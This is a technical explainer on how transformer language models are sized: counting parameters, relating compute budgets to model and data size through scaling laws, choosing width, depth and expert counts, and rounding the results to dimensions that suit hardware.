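# Deriving model architecture from a scaling target: choosing width, depth and expert count as parameters grow

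## What has to be chosen when a model is scaled up?

A large language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer contains many numbers, called parameters or weights, which training on text adjusts to improve the model's predictions. Much of the field's progress has come from making models larger and training them on more text.

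A developer who has settled on 100 billion parameters still has to decide how long the vectors inside the model should be, how many layers to stack and, in many recent designs, how many alternative blocks each layer should hold. These choices define the model's shape. The arithmetic linking shape to parameter count is simple enough to do by hand.

### Counting the parameters

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The length of each vector is the model's width, written d_model or d. The number of layers is its depth, L. Every layer has an attention part, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each vector separately. The feed-forward part maps the vector to a longer one, whose length is the feed-forward width d_ff, applies a simple nonlinear function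 and maps the result back to length d.

Nearly all the parameters sit in the matrices that carry out these steps. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual count. Attention has four matrices. Three of them turn each vector into a query, a key and a value; the layer compares one token's query with other tokens' keys to decide how much of each value to mix in. The fourth maps the mixture back into the model's main vector. In the standard design each matrix is d by d, so attention costs 4·d² parameters. (Layers split this work among several "heads" that run side by side, but the split does not change the count so long as the heads' lengths add up to d.) A plain feed-forward part has one matrix of d by d_ff and another of d_ff by d, or 2·d·d_ff parameters. The classic choice is d_ff = 4d, which makes 8·d². Over the whole stack:

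N ≈ L·(4·d² + 2·d·d_ff) = 12·L·d² when d_ff = 4d

Width enters squared and depth does not. Doubling the number of layers doubles the model, while doubling the width quadruples it.

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a good check because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gives its dimensions as 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a feed-forward width four times that.

| Part of GPT-3 | Formula | Parameters |
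|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4·d² | 0.60 billion |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 8·d² | 1.21 billion |
| All 96 layers | 12·L·d² | 173.9 billion |
| Token embeddings | 50,257·d | 0.62 billion |
| Position embeddings | 2,048·d | 0.03 billion |
| Sum | | 174.6 billion |

The sum comes within 0.3% of the published 175.0 billion. The embeddings in the table are lookup matrices, with one vector for each entry in the vocabulary and one for each position in the context window. They add little to the total in GPT-3. In the smallest model of the same family, with 12 layers and a width of 768, the embeddings hold 40 million of the published 125 million parameters, about a third, and the layers hold the other 85 million. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N because this gave cleaner trends in their data. Other authors include them, so two papers can give different sizes for the same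 small model.

### Newer layers, different constants

The 12 in the formula belongs to the layer design of 2020, and two later habits change it.

Many models now use a gated feed-forward part, in which two input matrices each produce a vector of length d_ff and the layer multiplies the two vectors element by element. With the output matrix, that makes three matrices and 3·d·d_ff parameters. To compare this fairly with the plain version, Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, cut d_ff by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 at a width of 768. This lowers the feed-forward ratio from 4 to 8/3 and keeps the feed-forward total at 8·d². Not every designer makes this cut. An exercise in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses 64 layers of width 4,096 with three feed-forward matrices and the full ratio of 4. Each layer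 has 16·d² parameters, so the layers total 17.2 billion, compared with 12.9 billion at the plain version's 12·d² per layer.

Attention has changed as well. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache. *GQA* (2023) shrinks this cache with grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups that each share a single key head and a single value head. *HydraHead* (2026) describes this as the predominant arrangement in modern models. With H query heads in G groups, the key and value matrices each shrink from d by d to d by d·G/H, so the attention parameter count falls from 4·d² to 2·d²·(1 + G/H). For 64 query heads in 8 groups, that is 2.25·d².

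A layer with grouped attention and a gated feed-forward part at ratio 8/3 has about 10.25·d² parameters. The constant ranges from roughly 10 to 16 depending on the design, and using the wrong one to calculate width from a parameter count can make the width wrong by about 15%.

### Total and active parameters

The models described so far are dense, meaning that every token passes through every weight. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

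In a layer of width d = 1,000, ordinary attention has 4·d², or 4 million, parameters. If the layer also has 8 experts, each a plain feed-forward block with 8·d², or 8 million, parameters, it stores 4 + 8 × 8 = 68 million. A router small enough to ignore picks 2 experts per token, so each token uses only 4 + 2 × 8 = 20 million. Summed over all layers, the stored weights are the total parameters N, and the weights used for a token are the active parameters N_a. In this example, the activation ratio, the share of experts used per token, is 25%, and the expansion ratio N / N_a is 3.4. Adding 8 more experts would raise the total to 132 million without changing the active count.

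Layers with different designs can have the same total and active parameter counts. If each expert is split into four, so that the layer has 32 experts of 2 million parameters each, and the router chooses 8 of them, the layer still has 68 million total and 20 million active parameters.

Published models have separated total from active parameters much further than this example does. A table of training runs kept by the research group Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 with about 670 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, an expansion ratio of 18. Kimi K2 has a trillion total and 32 billion active, a ratio of 31.

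### What the target can be

A scaling target may be a parameter count, but developers often start from a training-compute budget, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) available for the whole run. As Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), developers tend to know this budget in advance because it depends on how many accelerator chips they have and for how long.

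A memory limit constrains the total parameter count N, because the machine must store every weight, including those of idle experts. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes. The key-value cache needs additional memory. With ordinary attention it grows with L·d rather than L·d², so two models with equal parameter counts can need caches of quite different sizes. Serving cost depends heavily on the number of active parameters, N_a, because generating one token takes about 2·N_a operations.

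Compute per token, active parameters and total parameters mostly rise and fall together in a dense model, but not in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats them as three separate resources, standing for computation, weight access and storage. Three of the paper's designs needed nearly the same compute per token but ranged from 5.3 to 10.0 billion total parameters. A developer who specifies only a compute budget therefore leaves the memory budget open.

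### From a compute budget to a model size

A widely used rule connects compute to size:

C ≈ 6·N·D

Here C is training compute, D is the number of training tokens and N is the parameter count, which is replaced by N_a for an MoE. The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses 2 of them, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, uses the other 4, because it needs two matrix products for each one in the forward pass. One product gives the correction to the weights, and the other carries the error signal back to the layer below.

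For GPT-3, with 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations. For DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters, it gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10²⁴. Using total instead of active parameters would overstate the number of operations by a factor of 18.

The rule leaves out the compute used to compare queries with keys, which involves no weights and grows with context length. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates this compute as T/(8·d) of the rest, where T is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width. At a context of 8,192 tokens, this adds an eighth to the compute of a model of width 8,192, but doubles it at a width of 1,024. Shape therefore affects compute even when N does not change. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, wrote their own function for counting compute because the factor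 of 6 was too inaccurate for very wide and very narrow models. Wan and colleagues, training small MoE models at a context of 8,192, sampled designs whose compute per token ranged from 7 to 17 times the active parameters. The rule is accurate enough for large models at ordinary context lengths.

One budget can still pay for a big model trained briefly or a small one trained for a long time. Choosing between them takes a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss (how badly the model predicts held-back text) from size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that with ample data, loss falls as a power of N: each doubling of the parameter count multiplies it by about 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a term for each quantity:

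L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this formula L stands for loss, not depth. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the second and third terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too little training data. Minimizing the sum while holding training compute, 6·N·D, constant gives the compute-optimal size. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated this optimum by three methods, and in all of them parameters and tokens grew at about the same rate. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data.

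Hoffmann and colleagues' results implied a ratio of roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Their projections ranged from 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model to 21.2 trillion for a 1-trillion-parameter model. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

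Substituting D = 20·N into the compute rule gives C ≈ 120·N², so a budget of 10²⁴ operations is enough to train a dense model with about 91 billion parameters on about 1.8 trillion tokens.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was a 2022 finding for one objective and one set of experiments, and developers have since moved a long way from it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected figures for 257 base models. The median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters had trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, and the median with 10 to 100 billion on 210. The main reason is that smaller models are cheaper to serve on every query. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that once the budget covers repeated sampling at serving time as well as training, the best choice shifts towards smaller models and more data.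 At 200 tokens per parameter, the same 10²⁴ operations can train a model of only 29 billion parameters.

Researchers disagree about the optimal balance of model size and training data even when they consider only training compute. *Skaling* (2026) used the local slopes of measured losses to estimate the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and found that it falls as compute grows. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a Chinchilla-type formula fitted to the same data gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the newer fits give between 20 and 40. McLeish and colleagues found that the exponent relating optimal model size to compute varied between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on which of their checkpoints they included in the fit.

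For MoE models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per parameter counting only active parameters, and 22 counting all of them.

### One equation, several unknowns

Suppose those choices lead to the dense model with 91 billion parameters. The formula N = 12·L·d² still leaves the depth L and the width d undetermined. A width of 8,192 needs about 113 layers, a width of 12,288 needs 50, and a width of 16,384 needs 28. All three combinations give about the target parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues trained one model with 48 layers at width 1,600 and another with 207 layers at width 768, and their parameter counts differ by less than 1%.

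Treating width and depth as the only two unknowns is already a simplification, because it takes the ratio of feed-forward width (d_ff) to model width as given. At a model width of 12,288, halving the depth from 50 layers to 25 leaves the parameter count unchanged if d_ff rises from 4 to 10 times the model width. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) built families of models this way in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, trading layers against feed-forward width at 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. The number of key-value groups is also a free choice.

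Adding experts leaves more to choose. Wan and colleagues started from 16 dimensions. They fixed the context length, the attention heads and the number of experts (288, with 8 routed to each token), and took the split between model size and data from a scaling law. Seven quantities remained: compute per token, active parameters, total parameters, width, the number of dense layers, the number of mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers and the width of each expert. Three equations connect them, which leaves four degrees of freedom. A developer who sets compute per token, active parameters and total parameters in advance still has one quantity to choose, and Wan and colleagues chose the model's width.

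The equations alone don't determine a model's shape, so another constraint is needed. It may be a fixed ratio carried over from earlier designs, a regression on the shapes of published models, or a scaling law that includes shape among its variables. Brown and colleagues chose GPT-3's exact dimensions to suit the layout of the model across GPUs, relying on Kaplan and colleagues' evidence that loss is not very sensitive to shape. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted size and data carefully but took the ratio of width to depth from existing work, going slightly less deep than it advised because shallower models ran faster on their hardware. They estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would be about a quarter of Gopher's size. They built Chinchilla at that size by keeping all 80 of Gopher's layers and halving the width from 16,384 to 8,192. Keeping the width and cutting the depth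 to 20 layers would have met the same parameter count.

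## How does a parameter or compute target become a list of layer sizes?

The 91-billion-parameter model from the end of the last section still needs a width and depth. Fixing the ratio of width to depth at 64 gives it 123 layers, while a curve fitted to the depths of DeepMind's Chinchilla models gives it 80.

### Fixing the ratio of width to depth

Write a for the aspect ratio, so that d = a·L. Substituting this into N = 12·L·d² leaves depth as the only unknown:

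N = 12·a²·L³

L = (N / (12·a²))^(1/3)

With a = 64, the quantity 12·a² is 49,152. Dividing 91.3 billion by 49,152 gives about 1.86 million, and the cube root of that is the depth, 123 layers. The width is 64 times the depth, or about 7,870.

Depth and width both grow as the cube root of the parameter count N, so a model with eight times the parameters is twice as deep and twice as wide. If the target is a compute budget C and the developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, then C = 120·N². Depth then grows only as the sixth root of compute, so doubling it takes 64 times the compute.

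The result depends a good deal on a, the ratio of width to depth. For a fixed parameter count, depth varies as a^(-2/3), so raising a from 64 to 128 changes the model from 123 layers of width 7,870 to 77 layers of width 9,910. The design of the layer matters less, because depth varies inversely with only the cube root of the coefficient of d². If a layer has 16·d² parameters instead of 12·d², depth falls by 9%.

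Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open-source project for training small chat models from scratch, derives a model's width and number of attention heads from its depth. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy calls the depth setting "the single knob" from which everything else follows. The training script, *base_train.py*, multiplies the depth by 64 and rounds up to a multiple of 128, the length of one head, to get the width. It then divides the width by 128 to get the number of heads. Twenty layers give a width of 1,280 and 10 heads. According to nanochat's README, matching the capability of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, takes about 26 layers, which gives a width of 1,664 and 13 heads.

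The feed-forward part in nanochat is the plain kind with a ratio of 4, so 12·L·d² applies without adjustment. For 20 layers it gives 393 million parameters. The first 20-layer model that the project published has 561 million. The other 168 million sit in two tables of 65,536 by 1,280, one holding the token embeddings and the other turning the final vector into a prediction. Anyone who put 561 million into the cube-root formula would get 22 or 23 layers instead of 20. For a small model it is safer to solve

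N = 12·a²·L³ + 2·V·a·L

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Newer versions need a further correction because they add embeddings to the attention values in every second layer. *GPT-1900 D34 Reasoning SFT v2* describes a model with these embeddings, 34 layers, a width of 2,176 and 3.29 billion parameters. The layer formula covers only 1.93 billion. Seventeen extra embedding tables of 32,768 by 2,176 would account for another 1.21 billion, and the ordinary input and output tables would account for the rest. These tables take memory but almost no computation, so a parameter target that includes them is a poor guide to depth.

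Depth also determines how long nanochat trains. The current script allows 10.5 training tokens for each parameter in the layer matrices and the output table. An earlier version, which survives in a copy as nanochatt's *base_train.py*, allowed 20 tokens for every parameter of any kind. For 20 layers, the old rule gives 11.2 billion tokens and the new one, with a vocabulary of 32,768, gives about 4.6 billion. The figure of 10.5 comes from training runs. The nanochat documentation describes a sweep over models of 8 to 20 layers at four compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations. By default, the script gives all of these models the same width-to-depth ratio of 64, apart from rounding, so the sweep compares model sizes but does not test that ratio.

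According to a comment in the earlier script, designers usually let the ratio rise from 64 to 128 as models grow. A regression on real models gives almost exactly the same increase.

### Reading depth off the Chinchilla models

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, wanted to know how large a training run can get before moving data between chips slows it down. For that they needed to guess the shapes of models that nobody had built. They found little good research on how performance depends on the balance of width and depth, so they took the many models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained for the Chinchilla work and fitted a power law to their depths:

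L ≈ 3.67·(N/10⁶)^0.27

The fit has an R² of 94.7%, so the curve accounts for nearly all of the variation in depth among those models. This measures how consistently DeepMind's researchers chose their depths, not how well the depths worked. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the paper, states that the regression "can at best be considered weak evidence" for how depth should grow, because Hoffmann and colleagues never tested whether their policy was optimal.

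Using the formula takes two steps. For 1 billion parameters, N/10⁶ is 1,000, and 1,000^0.27 is 6.46. Multiplying by 3.67 gives 23.7 layers. The parameter count then fixes the width:

d = √(N / (12·L)) = √(10⁹ / (12 × 23.7)) ≈ 1,875

The table sets this beside the constant ratio of 64, with 12·d² parameters per layer in both cases.

| Parameters | Layers at ratio 64 | Width at ratio 64 | Layers, regression | Width, regression | Ratio, regression |
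|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27 | 1,750 | 24 | 1,875 | 79 |
| 91 billion | 123 | 7,870 | 80 | 9,740 | 122 |
| 175 billion | 153 | 9,770 | 96 | 12,350 | 129 |
| 1 trillion | 273 | 17,500 | 153 | 23,300 | 153 |

The constant-ratio rule and the regression give similar depths and widths at a billion parameters but very different ones at a trillion. Depth grows as the parameter count to the power 1/3 under the constant-ratio rule and 0.27 under the regression. With a thousandfold increase in parameters, the model becomes 10 times deeper and 10 times wider under the constant-ratio rule, compared with 6.5 times deeper and 12.4 times wider under the regression.

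Under the regression, the aspect ratio grows slowly, as N^0.095. It passes 64 at about 107 million parameters, where the two curves cross, and reaches 128 at about 158 billion. The coder's rule of thumb and the regression therefore describe the same practice.

At 175 billion parameters, the regression nearly reproduces the shape of GPT-3, which has 96 layers of width 12,288 and was not among the models in the fit. But a constant width-to-depth ratio of 128 also gives 96 layers at this size, because 128 is GPT-3's own ratio. Most of the disagreement in the table comes from using 64 as the ratio. With a ratio of 128, a trillion-parameter model would have 172 layers of width 22,000, only about 12% deeper than the regression gives. Determining whether the best ratio stays constant would require training experiments.

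### From a compute budget to a sparse model

The regression covers only dense models. For their simulations, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph needed a complete recipe, including the number of experts, and they built it on a simplified model. The model has L blocks, each with E experts, and each expert has two matrices of d by d_ff. There are no separate attention weights. A router sends each token to one expert per block, so a token uses 1/E of the weights. They call E the sparsity factor, and in this model it equals both the number of experts and the expansion ratio N / N_a.

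| Quantity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward width | d_ff = 4·d |
| Number of blocks | L = 0.10056·(d·d_ff)^0.3751 |
| Sparsity factor | E = 8·(d·d_ff / (4·12,288²))^(1/2), or 1 for a dense model |
| Total parameters | N = 2·L·E·d·d_ff |
| Training tokens | D = 20·N |
| Training compute | C = 120·N² / E |

The last line is the usual 6·N_a·D, with N/E active parameters and 20·N tokens.

With the feed-forward ratio fixed at 4, depth and sparsity depend only on the width d. The depth rule becomes L ≈ 0.169·d^0.75, and the sparsity rule becomes E = d/1,536.

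For example, a budget of 10²⁷ operations, about 20 times the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in 2024, gives a dense model (E = 1) N = √(10²⁷/120), or 2.9 trillion parameters. The blocks have to hold these parameters, so 8·L·d² = 2.9 × 10¹². Substituting the depth rule gives 1.35·d^2.75 = 2.9 × 10¹², so the width d is about 30,400. The depth rule then gives 390 blocks, and the data rule gives 58 trillion tokens.

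For a sparse model, the width d has to be found directly from compute because the sparsity factor E changes with width. Writing N and E in terms of d turns the compute rule into C ≈ 0.143·d^6.5, which gives a width of about 19,200 at 10²⁷ operations. The other rules then give 277 blocks, a sparsity factor of 12.5, 10.2 trillion total parameters, 0.82 trillion active parameters and about 204 trillion training tokens.

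The recipe also sets the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between weight updates. The batch size is 2²²·E^(1/2)·(C / (3 × 10²³))^(1/6), which gives 16 million tokens for the dense model and 57 million for the sparse one. Both runs take about 3.6 million updates because training tokens and batch size both grow with the square root of E.

### Which assumption produces which number

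The most startling of these figures, 204 trillion tokens, comes from counting 20 tokens per *total* parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio from dense models, so their work does not settle whether to count total or active parameters in a sparse one. The sparse model in the example trains on 250 tokens per active parameter.

The same decision also shrinks the active part of the model. Solving the compute rule for N gives

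N = √(C·E / 120) and N_a = √(C / (120·E))

At a given compute budget, a sparse model has √E times as many total parameters as a dense model, but its active parameter count is smaller by the same factor. With E at 12.5, that factor is about 3.5. The sparse model is narrower and shallower because so much of the compute goes into processing extra tokens.

Changing one rule at a time shows how much hangs on it:

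| Rules at 10²⁷ operations | Total parameters | Active parameters | Width | Blocks | E | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.9 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 30,400 | 390 | 1 | 58 trillion |
| Sparse, full recipe | 10.2 trillion | 0.82 trillion | 19,200 | 277 | 12.5 | 204 trillion |
| Sparse, E held at 8 | 8.2 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 20,800 | 294 | 8 | 163 trillion |
| Sparse, 20 tokens per active parameter | 57 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 30,400 | 390 | 19.8 | 58 trillion |

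Setting the data at 20 tokens per active parameter, instead of 20 per total parameter, raises the total size more than fivefold and cuts the data by a factor of 3.5. The active part becomes identical to the dense model, and the experts add to the total. A forecast of "10 trillion parameters at 10²⁷ operations" from this recipe therefore depends mostly on the data rule.

There is little evidence for either version. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list it as an open question whether the best amount of data for a sparse model grows in proportion to its total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is close to their rule, at 22 tokens per total parameter, but that is one team's choice, and DeepSeek may have had reasons to train past the compute-optimal point.

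The sparsity factor of 12.5 has even less support, though less depends on it. The authors take a factor of 8, which they give for GPT-4, assign it to GPT-3's width of 12,288, and scale it in proportion to width. They also write that it is not clear how the factor should scale. One mixture-of-experts scaling law they consulted held the number of experts at 64. As the third row shows, keeping E at 8 would lower the total parameter count by a fifth and raise the active count by a quarter.

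The authors write that the scaling rules "are not as well-justified as we would like them to be," which they attribute to a lack of solid evidence. They matched published figures where they had them and elsewhere chose exponents by argument. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, turned the rules for data, batch size, depth and sparsity into settings that users can change, which is probably the right way to treat them.

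### Why 198 blocks and 96 layers do not match

The 390 blocks in the dense example are suspect for a separate reason. The paper's two rules for depth supposedly come from the same Chinchilla models, but they give different depths for GPT-3. The block rule gives 198 blocks based on GPT-3's width, while the layer regression gives 96 layers based on its parameter count.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge in a footnote that the two rules appear inconsistent. They explain that the Chinchilla models' parameter counts include attention weights, while the toy model counts only the feed-forward blocks. We can check how much of the inconsistency this explains.

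Start with the regression and substitute the toy model's own count for a dense model, N = 2·L·d·d_ff. Depth now appears on both sides. Collecting the terms gives

L ≈ 0.046·(d·d_ff)^0.370

which is 82 layers at GPT-3's width. Now put the attention weights back. A layer then has 12·d² parameters, or 3·d·d_ff, and the coefficient rises from 0.046 to 0.054. The answer is 95 layers, close to GPT-3's real depth.

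Including attention moves the result in the right direction, but only from 82 to 95, while the block rule gives 198. The exponents are nearly the same, at 0.370 and 0.375, but the coefficient is 0.101 instead of 0.054. The block rule stays at 2.0 to 2.1 times the corrected regression for any width between 1,000 and 30,000.

A more generous reading is that the extra blocks make up for the attention weights the toy model lacks. A GPT-3 layer holds 1.5 times as many parameters as one of the toy model's blocks, so 96 layers would become 144 blocks, which is still 54 fewer than the toy model has.

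Counting the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate blocks would fit a factor of two, since GPT-3 would then have 192 blocks. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit well with the paper's description, in which attention's matrices merge into the feed-forward block.

The 390 blocks are not equivalent to 390 transformer layers. With attention counted, the layer regression gives 204 layers of width 34,400 for the same 2.9 trillion parameters, which changes the width by 13% and the depth by almost half. Nanochat's constant ratio of 64 happens to give 389 layers at this size, so a forecaster who compared it with the block rule could mistake the coincidence for confirmation.

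### Rounding to sizes that hardware can use

None of these formulas produces whole numbers. A width of 7,870 would also be awkward to build, because attention divides the width into heads of equal length, commonly 128, and 7,870 would give about 61.5 heads.

The nanochat script sets width to 64 times the depth, rounded up to a multiple of 128. Even depths need no rounding, but odd depths gain an extra 64 units of width, so models with 33 and 34 layers have the same width of 2,176. In small models, the difference is large enough to distort comparisons. For example, a 13-layer model has a width of 896 instead of 832, which adds 16% to the parameters in its layers. The script includes a comment warning of this "unfair" advantage for odd depths.

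Number formats also limit layer sizes. The script can save time by running its matrix multiplications in FP8, a format with 8 bits per number, but the hardware requires both dimensions of a matrix to be divisible by 16. Widths that are multiples of 128 always meet this requirement, and the script leaves any matrix that doesn't meet it in the ordinary format.

Models too large for one GPU have a further constraint. Engineers cut their matrices into equal slices across several GPUs and assign equal groups of layers to successive sets of GPUs. Both practices favour matrix dimensions and layer counts with many divisors. The simulator of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph accepts only cluster sizes that meet such divisibility conditions. The 34-layer model with width 2,176 has 17 heads, which cannot be divided evenly among 2, 4 or 8 GPUs, but this hardly matters because the model is small enough to fit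 on one.

Rounding does matter for the 91-billion-parameter model. Rounding 61.5 heads up to 64 gives a width of 8,192, which splits evenly over 8, 16 or 32 GPUs. Each layer then holds 805 million parameters, so reaching the target would take 113.4 layers. Choosing 112 layers (16 × 7) gives 90.2 billion parameters, about 1% under the target, and the aspect ratio rises from 64 to 73. The regression's width of 9,740 instead gives 76 heads. Rounding up to 80 heads raises the width to 10,240, and 72 layers then give 90.6 billion parameters and an aspect ratio of 142.

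The sparse model at 10²⁷ operations has the same problem with its depth and expert count. Its width of about 19,200 needs no change because it is 150 times 128. Raising the depth from 277 blocks, a prime number, to 280 lets the blocks divide into 8 equal groups. A layer can't hold 12.5 experts, but splitting each expert in half gives 25 experts of half the feed-forward width, and activating 2 for each token keeps the same expansion ratio. These changes raise the total from 10.2 trillion parameters to 10.3 trillion.

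## Which proportions inside a layer are held fixed, and on what evidence?

The Chinchilla regression gives the 91-billion-parameter model 80 layers. At 12·d² parameters per layer, where d is the model's width, the width is then about 9,750. The factor of 12 is based on two proportions inside the layer, a feed-forward part 4 times as wide as the model and attention heads whose lengths add up to the model's width. The formula also assumes that every layer has the same width.

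Suppose only the feed-forward ratio is wrong. Write f for d_ff / d. A plain layer has (4 + 2·f)·d² parameters and a gated one (4 + 3·f)·d², so for the plain layer

d = √(N / (L·(4 + 2·f)))

With N at 91.3 billion and L at 80, the widths are:

| Feed-forward ratio | Plain layer | Width | Gated layer | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/3 | 9.33·d² | 11,060 | 12·d² | 9,750 |
| 4 | 12·d² | 9,750 | 16·d² | 8,450 |
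| 8 | 20·d² | 7,550 | 28·d² | 6,380 |

In a plain layer at fixed depth, lowering the feed-forward ratio from 4 to 8/3 makes the model 13% wider, and raising it to 8 makes it 23% narrower. If the developer fixes the ratio of width to depth instead, the changes shrink to +9% and −16%, because depth changes too. An easy mistake, shown in the gated column, is to build gated layers at the full ratio of 4 but still calculate width with 12·d². This gives a width of 9,750 and a model with 122 billion parameters, a third more than planned.

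### Where 4 and 8/3 come from

The 4:1 ratio of feed-forward width to model width dates from the original 2017 transformer, whose base version used widths of 2,048 and 512. The ratio worked, later designers copied it, and by 2020 Kaplan and colleagues were calling it "standard".

The ratio of 8/3 comes from giving a gated feed-forward part, with its three matrices, the same parameter count as a plain one at ratio 4:

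3·d·d_ff = 2·d·(4·d), which gives d_ff = (8/3)·d

Equal size is no evidence that 8/3 is the best ratio for a gated layer, and practice varies even within one model family. Meta's 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 models both use gated layers, but the ratio is 4 in the smaller model (8,192 over 2,048) and exactly 8/3 in the larger (8,192 over 3,072), according to the dimensions listed in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (Bian, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

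### How much the feed-forward ratio affects loss

Kaplan and colleagues tested the ratio of d_ff to width by changing d_ff and adjusting the width to keep the parameter count fixed. They reported that loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes, and concluded that performance depends very weakly on d_ff.

A few percent of loss is a significant difference, though. In the 2020 paper's scaling law, loss falls as N^(-0.076), so lowering it by 1% takes 14% more parameters, and lowering it by 3% takes almost 50% more. Wan and colleagues point out that loss in the 2020 data varied by more than 8% across all the configurations tested. The experiment rules out that a wrong ratio ruins a model, but a model with a wrong ratio could still need many more parameters to reach the same loss.

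In *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested several ratios below 4 in modern gated layers at 403 million parameters and got similar quality from all of them. The lower ratios used 3% to 12% more training compute, despite the equal parameter counts, because a lower ratio means a wider model. Matching parameter counts doesn't account for the extra compute a wider model needs to compare queries with keys and to apply the large output matrix that turns the final vector into a prediction.

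In a second experiment, they froze the output matrix to control for the extra training compute that a larger one would need. A model with a ratio of 1.5 and a width of 1,408 did consistently better than one with a ratio of 4 and a width of 1,024. (The formula above predicts that width should increase by a factor of √(16/8.5) ≈ 1.37, and the actual factor is 1,408/1,024 = 1.375.) So the lower ratio seems to help a little per parameter, but requires some extra compute.

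Bian and colleagues found a larger effect. They trained more than 200 models, holding depth fixed at each size, and measured the ratio of feed-forward parameters to attention parameters. Loss was U-shaped in this ratio, with the minimum far below the ratios commonly used. For a model with a billion parameters, the best ratio in their fit was 1.03, while LLaMA-3.2-1B has a ratio of 4.8. The table compares the results of training their recommended shapes and Meta's shapes on the same 100 billion tokens.

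| Model | Width | d_ff / d | Feed-forward to attention parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B shape | 2,048 | 4 | 4.8 | 2.803 |
| Recommended, 1 billion | 2,560 | 1.6 | 1.07 | 2.782 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B shape | 3,072 | 2.67 | 3.0 | 2.625 |
| Recommended, 3 billion | 4,096 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.619 |
| Recommended, 3 billion, refitted | 4,096 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 2.606 |

The gains are between 0.2% and 0.8% of loss. They don't belong to the feed-forward ratio alone, because the recommended models are also wider and spend more of their parameters on attention. The optimum isn't very stable either. The last row comes from a fit to the 1-billion-parameter models only, which moved the best ratio from about 1.06 to 1.23 and predicted the larger models better. Bian and colleagues take this as a sign that the coefficients shift with size. (They also use the split between attention and feed-forward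 weights to speed up serving.)

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also reports, from a toy experiment with one-layer models trained on synthetic sequences, that loss got much worse once the feed-forward width fell below the model width, while widening it beyond that brought only marginal improvements. This is weak evidence about a language model with 80 layers. Still, none of these results suggests that a ratio of 4 gives the lowest loss for a given number of parameters. A ratio between 1 and 3 does about as well or slightly better when the saved parameters go to model width or attention, and part of the case for 4 is that it uses less compute.

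The feed-forward part can change shape more radically than that. Liao and colleagues replaced the single wide block with several narrow ones in a row, a design they call an hourglass. Each narrow block shrinks the vector to less than the model's width, expands it again and adds the result back. Kaplan and colleagues and Petty and colleagues had both found narrow feed-forward parts worse than wide ones, but the new design stacks them. At 113 million parameters, with width, depth and attention unchanged, stacks of 5 to 10 narrow blocks reached losses of 3.742 to 3.752, compared with 3.766 for the ordinary layer.

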